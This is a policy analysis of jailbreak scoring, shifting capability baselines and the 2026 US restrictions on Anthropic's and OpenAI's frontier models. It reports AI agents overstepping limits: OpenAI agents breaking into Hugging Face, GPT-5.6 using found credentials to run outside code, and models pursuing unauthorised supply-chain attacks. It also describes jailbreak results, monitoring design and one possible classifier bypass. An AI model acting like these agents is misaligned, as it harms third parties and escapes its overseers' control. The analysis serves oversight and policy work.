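The two scales differ because a software flaw endangers the people who use the software. If two companies sell firewalls with the same hole, an attacker who wants to rob one company's customer gains nothing from the hole in the other's firewall. Each hole is as dangerous to that company's customers as it would be if the other didn't exist, so neither should lower the other's score. An attacker uses a jailbroken model against other people, however, and can use any model that gives the same help.

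CVSS also shows how officials can rely too heavily on a score. For years, the US government set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores. According to Resilient Cyber, these scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it. It also cites research finding that ranking flaws by CVSS alone did no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced those deadlines with a decision method that accounts for more of the circumstances.

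A jailbreak score also leaves out the circumstances in which a model is used. The same technique is much more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against one that only answers customers' questions. A developer can use a CJS level to decide which report to open first, but a regulator would need to know more before taking a model offline.

### Three models with the same weakness

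Comparing a model with its rivals creates a problem when the rivals have the same weakness. Suppose three companies' models will all help with a certain kind of attack, and attackers use each of them for 300 attacks a month. The following numbers are invented:

| Models withdrawn | Attacks that used them | Attacks that go ahead by other means | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 300 | 290 | 10 |
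| Any two | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| All three | 900 | 100 | 800 |

A regulator decides to withdraw a model only if doing so will prevent at least 100 attacks a month. It tests three models one at a time and finds that withdrawing any one of them would prevent only 10. It therefore leaves all three available, even though withdrawing them together would prevent 800 attacks a month.

Each test accurately measures the effect of withdrawing one model while the other two stay online. The three results add up to 30 attacks because they leave out those that can be prevented only by withdrawing all three models. If the regulator had already withdrawn two of the models, withdrawing the third would prevent 770 attacks, even though that model is no worse than the others.

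The CJS scale has the same problem. When assessors score a jailbreak of one model, the baseline includes the other two, so the capability gain is zero. They therefore rate all three jailbreaks CJS-0, even if the help is extremely dangerous.

The regulator can avoid this by asking how many attacks depend on the three models together before deciding what to do about each. The joint figure justifies action against all three, such as a common deadline for repairs, but not withdrawing just one, which would still prevent only 10 attacks. The joint figure would be much smaller if a fourth model with the same weakness were open-weight.

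A different kind of score treats a shared weakness as worse. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a formula that rates a technique out of 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average fidelity of the output)

In 0DIN's worked example, a technique scores 6.95 because it affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity. With the same subjects and fidelity, a technique that affected one vendor and two models would score 5.2, and one that affected every vendor and model would score 8.4.

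The two scales are compatible because 0DIN counts how many models the same technique works on, while Anthropic's scale measures whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere by any method. A prompt that works on every leading model could get a high 0DIN score and a low CJS level.

### How each release raises the baseline

The baseline also rises over time. Suppose testers rate hacking ability out of 100, the best public tool scores 40, and a rule requires special safeguards for any new model that scores more than 10 points above what is already public. Developers then release five models in turn, scoring 48, 56, 64, 72 and 80. Each is 8 points above the best public tool at the time, so none needs the safeguards. A developer who went straight from 40 to 80 would have needed them, although attackers would have ended up with the same ability.

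The real baseline has been rising quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cites estimates that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before it. It also says Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to break this trend, so open models may take longer to match them.

A moving baseline is sometimes right. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an ability considered advanced today may become routine for defenders. The Log4Shell example is persuasive because defenders have had years to repair their software, so finding the flaw is no longer worth much.

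But the baseline can also rise when the world has become more dangerous. If a company releases a powerful hacking model with poor safeguards, attackers gain a new tool and nobody has repaired anything. The capability gain from jailbreaking the next model drops to zero, just as it did for Log4Shell. So an assessor who finds a low capability gain should record why it is low.

80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* argues that society should respond to a model's absolute ability and the overall trend, whether or not the model is far ahead of its rivals. It notes that security fixes to the Firefox browser rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and that most people have no reason to care how much of the rise was due to Mythos alone. This is a good argument for preparing hospitals and banks for attacks by capable models, but a weaker one for withdrawing a single model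 while attackers can switch to another.

### Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release

Developers' own rules use baselines that shift as other models improve. For example, Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as lower-risk once other models can find them, so a rival's release can lead it to loosen Fable 5's safeguards even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Anthropic defends the concession by arguing that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws that anyone can find. It doesn't extend the concession to ransomware or other malware, even if rivals' models will write it, and it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

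Some developers have written broader clauses into their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling severe risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, based on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to the risk in such a case. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

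This reasoning cleared all three models in the example above. Each developer can correctly say that its model adds little risk as long as the others stay unchanged. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits the harm, but the least careful company still sets the level the others have to beat.

Developers can reply that keeping a safeguard doesn't protect anyone if attackers have already moved to a rival's model. Developers may also lose honest customers to a less careful company. These concerns justify relaxing a safeguard that blocks mostly harmless work, but they are a poor reason to relax one that blocks help with a pandemic virus, because removing it would make the virus easier to get even if a rival's model was already giving some people the same help.

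These clauses matter more as governments come to rely on the frameworks. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues observe in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. If a law only requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can relax its safeguards under such a clause without breaking the law.

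### Choosing a baseline

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. At least four baselines are possible, and they can give very different results for the same jailbreak.

**Every tool an attacker can reach** includes criminal services, stolen software and jailbroken rivals. Comparing a jailbreak with all of these is the best guide to what attackers will do if one model goes offline, but it lets weak safeguards at one company excuse weak safeguards at another. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks of the two weakest and none of the two strongest. If assessors count everything the two weakest models will do once jailbroken, a new jailbreak of one of the strongest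 may add nothing.

A **lawful-tools baseline** includes only what an honest security worker could buy or download, such as scanners and open-weight models. Developers then can't cite a criminal service as proof that their own model is harmless. But criminals do use such services, so this baseline exaggerates how much withdrawing the model would hinder them.

**Rival models with their safeguards on.** Under this comparison, a jailbreak adds nothing only if other models give the same help to anyone who asks. Anthropic used it in June when it said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. A developer can no longer defend itself by showing that a rival's safeguard can be broken, but it can still point to a rival that never built one.

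One possible baseline is **the tools available on the model's release date**. A developer can measure this before launch, and no later release by a rival will change it. But it goes out of date. A model released in early December 2021 would still get a high score today for finding Log4Shell. This baseline also doesn't solve the problem of the three models unless they came out together. If they came out one after another, the first would be part of the baseline for the other two. A regulator could fix this by choosing a single date for a whole generation of models, before any of them came out. The EU's code of practice for AI developers instead compares a model with a reference model.

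A regulator making an urgent decision about a single model should include in its baseline every tool that attackers can reach, because it needs to know whether withdrawing the model will stop anyone. When it decides what all developers must repair, it should leave those developers' models out of the baseline. Otherwise, each company can cite the others' failure to fix the weakness as evidence that the weakness is harmless.

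## Whether competing models are alike, and whether they were treated alike

Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June by comparing it with rival models, but the only published tests of Amazon's findings on those rivals were Anthropic's own. Independent testers have measured how much work it takes to jailbreak various leading models and how well those models can hack when nothing restrains them. Both measurements help show whether the US government had good reason to treat Fable 5 more harshly than its competitors.

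### How hard each model is to break

AISI jailbroke every system it had tested up to October 2025, but some took far longer than others, partly because of what the testers asked for. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies reported that it took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

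AISI gives two explanations for the gap between subjects. Companies sometimes build extra monitoring for only one kind of misuse, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block. Hacking has many innocent uses, so cyber safeguards will probably be weaker than biological ones at most companies. Consistent with this, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on deliberately difficult test sets, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

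AISI's times are for experts, and it expects a novice would take far longer. The times also measure how long it took to make a model comply, which doesn't show that a novice could use the answer.

Two outside groups tested Anthropic's models around the time of the order. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three other models checked each apparent success. Franco concluded that sustained automated attacks could still reliably break even the best models. But he tested only Anthropic's models, so his results can't show whether Fable 5 was easier to break than GPT-5.5.

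The security company 0DIN, which promotes its own scanner for this kind of testing, tried a catalogue of known attacks on three generations of Anthropic's models. It found 130 working jailbreaks of Opus 4.7, 91 of Opus 4.8 and 11 of Fable 5. The June order cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum, but the true number would have to be about eight times that to match Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. If officials had ranked the two models by how easy they were to jailbreak, they would have restricted Opus 4.8 first.

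AISI also helped to test Fable 5 before launch, but *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its posts up to late October 2026, includes no evaluation of that model's safeguards. AISI's findings on GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next model after GPT-5.5, appear in OpenAI's system card. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to block them. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

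By contrast, Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. If both companies' accounts are right, AISI took part in testing both models and found universal jailbreaks in only one.

The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, which let AISI read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this information. Anthropic hasn't said whether AISI got the same access to Fable 5's safeguards. A company that lets testers see more will have more jailbreaks to report, and it would be perverse for a regulator to punish it for that.

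OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks using the best jailbreak found, against 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. The attack succeeded 10% of the time against an early version of the safeguards and never succeeded after repairs. This result covers only one attack, and AISI's results suggest that others remained to be found.

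### Chinese and open-weight models

The US government has published evidence of large differences between models. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

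CAISI did this work under a presidential plan that directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the test also left out any filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service, because CAISI ran the model weights locally. This is a reasonable way to test an open-weight model, because an attacker can also avoid those filters.

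FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* later found a similar weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request that testers made directly, so testing only direct requests would have made it look as safe as any other model. But low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time, and a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

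These results help interpret Anthropic's reproduction tests, which included the older Kimi K2.7. A Kimi model could match Fable 5 on the one exploit in Amazon's report and still be far behind the best American models on harder work. Anthropic's finding about the exploit may well be true, but it doesn't make Kimi a substitute for Mythos 5.

However, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker unskilled at jailbreaking might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a much stronger model that refuses his requests. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so its help would be of some use against a small, poorly defended company.

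Open-weight models are also catching up. UK AISI estimated that they trailed closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about eight months, but in general capability rather than hacking, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

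Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, adding, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber."

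The limited preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

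A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission for its release. A White House official replied, as Axios reported, that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing before a release. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5. OpenAI had seen this happen, so its choice to comply was voluntary only in a limited sense.

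The table sets the two cases beside two models that stayed available. The figures for the network attack come from the same 32-step simulation.

| Model | Hacking ability | Safeguards | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all rivals | One known bypass from Amazon; no universal jailbreak by 30 June, according to Anthropic | Required a licence for all foreign access; the model was offline for about 18 days |
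| GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed the network attack in 7 of 10 attempts | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch to approved partners, which delayed public release by 13 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed it in 2 of 10 attempts | AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours | Left it on public sale |
| Kimi K3 | Completed it in 1 of 10 attempts | Did not stop exploit work | Tested it and published the results |

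Forkast, a trade news site, called the difference between the first two rows a "notable policy asymmetry", because AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 may have been more serious than the one that led to the order against Fable 5. OpenAI's view of the risk supports this. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps, and an attacker who needs a new trick for each step will struggle. By that standard, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were dangerous, and Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, which needed people to turn the model's fixes into test scripts by hand, looks much less so.

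OpenAI's policy also lets GPT-5.6's users debug code and look for vulnerabilities in it, as long as a person leads the work. That sounds a lot like what Amazon's researchers did. If so, behaviour that OpenAI treats as ordinary use counted as a breach at Anthropic, which had tried to block it.

### Reasons that might justify the difference

Hacking ability best explains which models the government restricted. Officials said in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos had to go through the administration. The government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which meet that threshold, but not GPT-5.5 or the Kimi models, which fall below it.

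It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 is much more capable than GPT-5.5. AISI's simulation showed a gap of 7 successes to 2, but with ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by that much about 7% of the time. The private testing company Irregular judged GPT-5.6 on par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. In its test on current software and hardware, GPT-5.6 solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. GPT-5.6 found some serious, previously unknown flaws, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. If GPT-5.6 was dangerous enough to hold back, officials should have been able to say what it could do that GPT-5.5 couldn't.

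Hacking ability also can't explain why the restrictions ended. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 became any worse at hacking in the meantime, so something else must have satisfied the government.

On the published evidence, a decision based on the strength of the safeguards would have favoured Anthropic. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought Fable 5's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. 0DIN found far fewer working attacks on Fable 5 than on earlier models, while AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The government may have had secret test results that reversed this ranking, but it hasn't said so.

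A better case for treating OpenAI more gently is that it was more willing to fix problems. OpenAI gave private testers access from 3 June and says it dealt with everything they found before launch. It was also working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios's source. When officials asked OpenAI to hold the model back, it did. Anthropic's executives argued in response to a similar request that the bypass didn't matter. A regulator who has to rely on a company's cooperation can reasonably take this into account.

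But the two companies had very different amounts of time. OpenAI had over a month to find and fix problems with an unreleased model, while Anthropic, according to a source there, had 90 minutes to take down a model that people were already using. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique by 30 June, and OpenAI blocked the specific jailbreaks that testers reported. Both companies therefore repaired their models in the sense of fixing what testers had found, but neither ensured that nobody would find another jailbreak. AISI was expecting more in GPT-5.6 when the government stopped objecting to its release.

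The number of users is a reason to treat Fable 5 more gently. Restricting it disrupted people's work because it had been public for three days, whereas GPT-5.6 had no public users when officials intervened. A larger audience includes more potential attackers, but officials never said that Fable 5 had more of them than GPT-5.5 did. They could have avoided the disruption by asking Anthropic to delay the launch, because government testers had already worked with the model.

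The government left Kimi alone because its legal reach was limited. Moonshot AI is a Chinese company, and when AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, Moonshot was planning to release the weights within four days. An American order could have done little to stop that, and nobody can recall copies of a model once people have downloaded them. But GPT-5.5 came from an American company and ran on servers the government could easily have reached, so legal limits can't explain why it stayed online.

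Together, these reasons justify restricting both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 while leaving the weaker models available, if the government can defend its threshold. They also justify taking a somewhat different tone with a company that cooperated early than with one that argued. They don't justify withdrawing Fable 5 because of a narrow bypass and then accepting GPT-5.6 while universal jailbreaks were still likely, unless the government knew something about either model that it hasn't published.

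### Whether the government was hostile to Anthropic

A simpler explanation is that officials disliked Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein calls the label legally dubious. The label is also odd, because the government later considered the company's model too valuable to share with foreigners.

Reporters described a wider feud. In the week after the order, Willison quoted an Atlantic article with a headline about the White House's "war against Anthropic".

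Defense Secretary Hegseth's public celebration of the June order is good evidence of how he felt about Anthropic, but the Commerce Department issued the order. The National Security Agency is a stronger link between the order and the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So part of the department that was fighting Anthropic in court was also urging another department to restrict it. But the agency also knows a great deal about hacking, and would have had reason to worry about Mythos 5 whoever had built it.

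Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That looked like strong evidence of discrimination, but it became much weaker ten days later, when news broke that officials had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If officials had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, they would have had no reason to delay its biggest competitor's new model just as customers were looking for a replacement for Fable 5.

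The source who spoke to Axios said OpenAI had been consulting officials since before the order. That is a more ordinary explanation for the restriction on OpenAI than the one someone who suspects hostility might give, which is that the government wanted to make the first order look fair, though that is possible too. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had worked closely for ten weeks with several agencies, including the Commerce Department and both of the White House offices that later approached OpenAI, on the approach behind the executive order. So some officials were cooperating with Anthropic on AI policy while others were in a legal fight with it.

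The way the episode ended is also evidence against there having been a campaign to destroy Anthropic. Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days and publicly praised the result. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* predicted that other developers would face similar government involvement. If they do, Anthropic will have been the first company to go through a process that they all face.

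The evidence best fits the explanation that officials were really concerned about hacking and treated Anthropic more harshly because they distrusted it. Hostility alone doesn't explain the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got a letter threatening criminal penalties. A neutral rule about capability doesn't explain that difference, although Anthropic's reluctance to take down its model may explain some of it.

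Proof of bad motives would make the government's undisclosed evidence less believable, but it wouldn't show that Fable 5 was safe, because a hostile official can still be right that a model is dangerous. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the process itself in Roytburg and Nolan's article, saying that the country had an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Without published criteria, neither a company that officials dislike nor an honest official can show whether the company was treated fairly.

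### When the model itself breaks in

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. No outsider had jailbroken them. If the government ranked cases by the harm done, this one would rank above the Amazon finding, because it had a victim, while Amazon's researchers had attacked nobody.

Signs of this kind of behaviour had appeared before GPT-5.6 came out. OpenAI reported in its system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what its user intended, though it rarely did so. When AISI gave the model an impossible task, it used credentials it had found to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at AISI.

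Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies in June's comparison, share another weakness. In an October post, UK AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. A month earlier, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the same kind of thing in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models.

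An order like the one in June would have been a poor response to the Hugging Face breach. It would have kept foreigners from using a model when the danger came from agents the developer itself was running. Withdrawing the model from the public wouldn't have helped much either, because the company could have kept running it internally. Officials would have had good reason to take a different measure, such as requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests better.

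But they would still owe both companies the same treatment in other respects. If Lutnick could ask Anthropic to report malicious activity and commit to fixing security risks after a bypass that hurt no one, he could ask at least as much of OpenAI after a break-in, and of Anthropic after the incident with Mythos 5.

### Grok's image tool

In January 2026, several countries restricted the image tool of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. This is a useful second case because it had nothing to do with hacking or the Pentagon.

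Other software could already make such pictures when Grok did, but capability gain is a poor guide to harm in this case. A woman whose classmate posts a fake nude of her is no better off because he could have made it with another app. Many people who do this are also acting on impulse. A teenager who gets a refusal may give up, unlike a professional hacker, who will find another model. Restricting a single image tool can therefore prevent a lot of harm even when substitutes exist.

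Grok also differed from many rivals in being part of a social network, X, where someone could ask for an altered photo in a public reply and everyone reading the conversation could see the result. For that reason alone, a country could reasonably act against Grok before acting against a standalone image generator.

Whether rivals deserved the same restrictions depends on how their tools respond to plain requests. A company whose tool makes such pictures on request is in much the same position as xAI. But if a tool makes them only after a difficult jailbreak, regulators could give the company time to fix the weakness, because it has at least tried to prevent them. Regulators could tell these cases apart by sending every tool the same requests, using photographs of adults who have agreed to take part.

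## Which narrower measures could replace withdrawal

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was necessary only if no milder measure would have protected people about as well. Fable 5 eventually returned with a milder measure, a new classifier aimed at the Amazon technique. If the aim was to contain the bypass, withdrawal could have been necessary only until Anthropic had built that classifier. The table compares other measures a developer or a government could use. The speeds are rough estimates, except for withdrawal, where Anthropic took both models down less than five hours after the letter arrived.

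| Measure | Speed | What it stops | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted classifier | Days to weeks | A known technique and its close variants | People whose honest requests look similar | An attacker rewords the request |
| Wider safety margin | Hours to days | Most requests near a dangerous subject | Everyone who works near that subject | An attacker disguises the subject |
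| Routing to a weaker model | Hours, if the developer already does it | Help that the weaker model can't give | People who needed the stronger model | The weaker model gives the same help |
| Account monitoring | Hours to days after misuse | Repeated misuse from one account | Users flagged by mistake | The attacker opens another account |
| Vetted access | Hours for customers already vetted, weeks for others | Use by strangers | Small firms, foreigners and independent researchers | A vetted customer misuses or leaks access |
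| Repair deadline | Whatever the deadline allows | Nothing until the repair is ready | Possible victims in the meantime | The developer rushes, or misses the date |
| Withdrawal | Hours | All use of the hosted model | Every user | Attackers move to another model |

Targeted classifiers, wider margins and routing all depend on software that recognises a suspicious request. A jailbreak that disguises the request can defeat all three at once. Vetted access and withdrawal don't have this weakness, which is the best reason to keep them available for the worst cases.

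### The repair of Fable 5

Anthropic says it worked closely with the government to train the new classifier, and that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It promised to reduce these false alarms but didn't say how many there were.

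The missing false-positive rate matters because honest programmers vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose a million people ask a model to fix some code and 100 of them are attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will stop 99 attackers and block about 10,000 honest users. The company could truthfully advertise the same 99% block rate if the classifier blocked ten times as many honest users.

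The claimed rate also applies only to the technique in the report. Anthropic's published classifier rules list translating code into a more secure language as benign, so the classifiers aren't meant to block it. An attacker might be able to ask for a translation instead of a fix, then compare the two versions to find the vulnerability the model removed. An outside tester should check whether this and similar variants work before anyone calls the flaw repaired.

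There is little independent confirmation that the repair worked. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, so a review probably took place, but the 99% figure is Anthropic's own. By Anthropic's account, CAISI praised the old safeguards as highly as the new ones, so its favourable verdict doesn't show that the repair improved anything.

It is unclear how much help the repair took away from attackers. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker can still get everything in the Amazon report from that model. The repair protects people only if the technique would also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, as the government feared and Anthropic denied.

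### What could have filled the gap

Anthropic has said that the classifier was in place by 30 June, but not when it was ready. Until it was ready, Anthropic could have blocked much more, as it had already done with biology. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and its filters couldn't yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones. Waiting for filters that could do this would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the block, which in its own tests reduced biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

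A similar block for code in June might have sent Opus 4.8 every request to review or repair software, and users could still have had Fable 5 for everything else. Recognising that a request involves code is easier than working out whether the person asking means harm, so engineers could probably have set this up in a day or two, though hardly in 90 minutes. The block would have been a serious loss to the many people who wanted Fable 5 mainly for programming, but they lost the model anyway, along with everyone else, when Anthropic withdrew it.

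Wide blocks annoy people even when they know the reason. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic had also made Fable 5 quietly give worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models. Critics said they couldn't trust a model that became less capable without notice, and within about a day of the launch Anthropic agreed to send those requests openly to Opus 4.8. A developer that routes requests elsewhere should therefore tell the user, even though doing so also lets an attacker know that a filter has caught him.

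OpenAI checks GPT-5.6 conversations in two stages to reduce false alarms. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a fast classifier scans every conversation, and in the two stronger versions a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If an answer looks dangerous, the system pauses it while a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. OpenAI may also respond to suspicious behaviour by reviewing a user's other conversations and suspending the account. Engineers doing legitimate security checks on code may still face refusals, delays or account reviews.

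Monitoring works best alongside a classifier. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of attempts at random. An attacker who can try 70 times has about an even chance of getting through at least once. If the developer suspends an account after five blocked attempts, the chance per account falls to about 5%. The attacker can get back to even odds by opening 14 accounts, unless identity checks make accounts hard to get. But if the classifier also flags 1% of harmless requests, a programmer who makes 100 requests a day will reach five blocks in about five days. Automatic suspension would lock out the developer's busiest customers, so a person has to review flagged accounts before they are suspended.

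### The partial return of Mythos 5

Vetted access can help distinguish legitimate hacking work from an attack, which classifiers can't reliably do from a prompt. Anthropic says in its published rules that the two differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A prompt seldom contains reliable evidence of either. The company therefore blocks activities such as writing exploits on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit them to people it knows are trustworthy.

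The government adopted this approach for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had cleared the model for more than 100 American companies and agencies. His letter removed the licence requirement for the organisations listed in its Annex A and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the copy Axios saw.

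Lutnick could have included a list of exempt companies in his first letter. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in Fortune, an earlier version of Mythos went to 12 American technology and financial firms in April, and then to about 40 more American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Exempting those companies on 12 June would have kept the model away from strangers and foreign militaries while letting known defenders keep using it. The legal tool allowed this, since Lutnick used the same kind of licence requirement, with exemptions, two weeks later.

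Officials may have skipped this step because the dispute over the South Korean telecommunications firm had cost Anthropic their trust in its judgement of whom to admit. That distrust was a reason to leave doubtful customers off the list, but a poor one for cutting off an American bank that the government had helped to choose. Officials might also have worried that Anthropic couldn't stop foreign employees of approved companies from using the model. The June list dealt with that by exempting those employees, which suggests that officials no longer considered them much of a risk.

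Haste is a likelier explanation. Sources told Axios that fast-moving technology and personality clashes led officials to use a "blunt instrument" instead of a more precise one. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told Congress that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law required none. In such a review, another agency might have asked what would happen to its own suppliers. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had worked diligently "in just two weeks". Although that is quick for a new licensing system, it was a long wait for defenders whom the government had already approved.

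The White House says it tried persuasion first and used export controls as a last resort. According to the South Korean news site DigitalToday, officials had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings, and Treasury Secretary Bessent told Amodei that he was making the wrong decision. Anthropic disputes this account. Even if it is accurate, the attempt to persuade Anthropic was about a flaw in Fable 5, which doesn't explain why vetted users of Mythos 5 also had to lose access.

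The list also had a drawback. It included only American organisations, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, while the original order had also cut off cyber defenders at international partners. Foreigners benefit too when an American company repairs a widely used program, but a European power company can't rely on those repairs to find the holes in software it wrote for itself.

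### What withdrawal cost

Most users lost work or had to move it to another model. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that stopped when the model became unavailable. The law firm Steptoe warned clients against letting anything critical depend on one model. It added that, at the extreme, global firms might have to base staff access to tools on citizenship instead of job.

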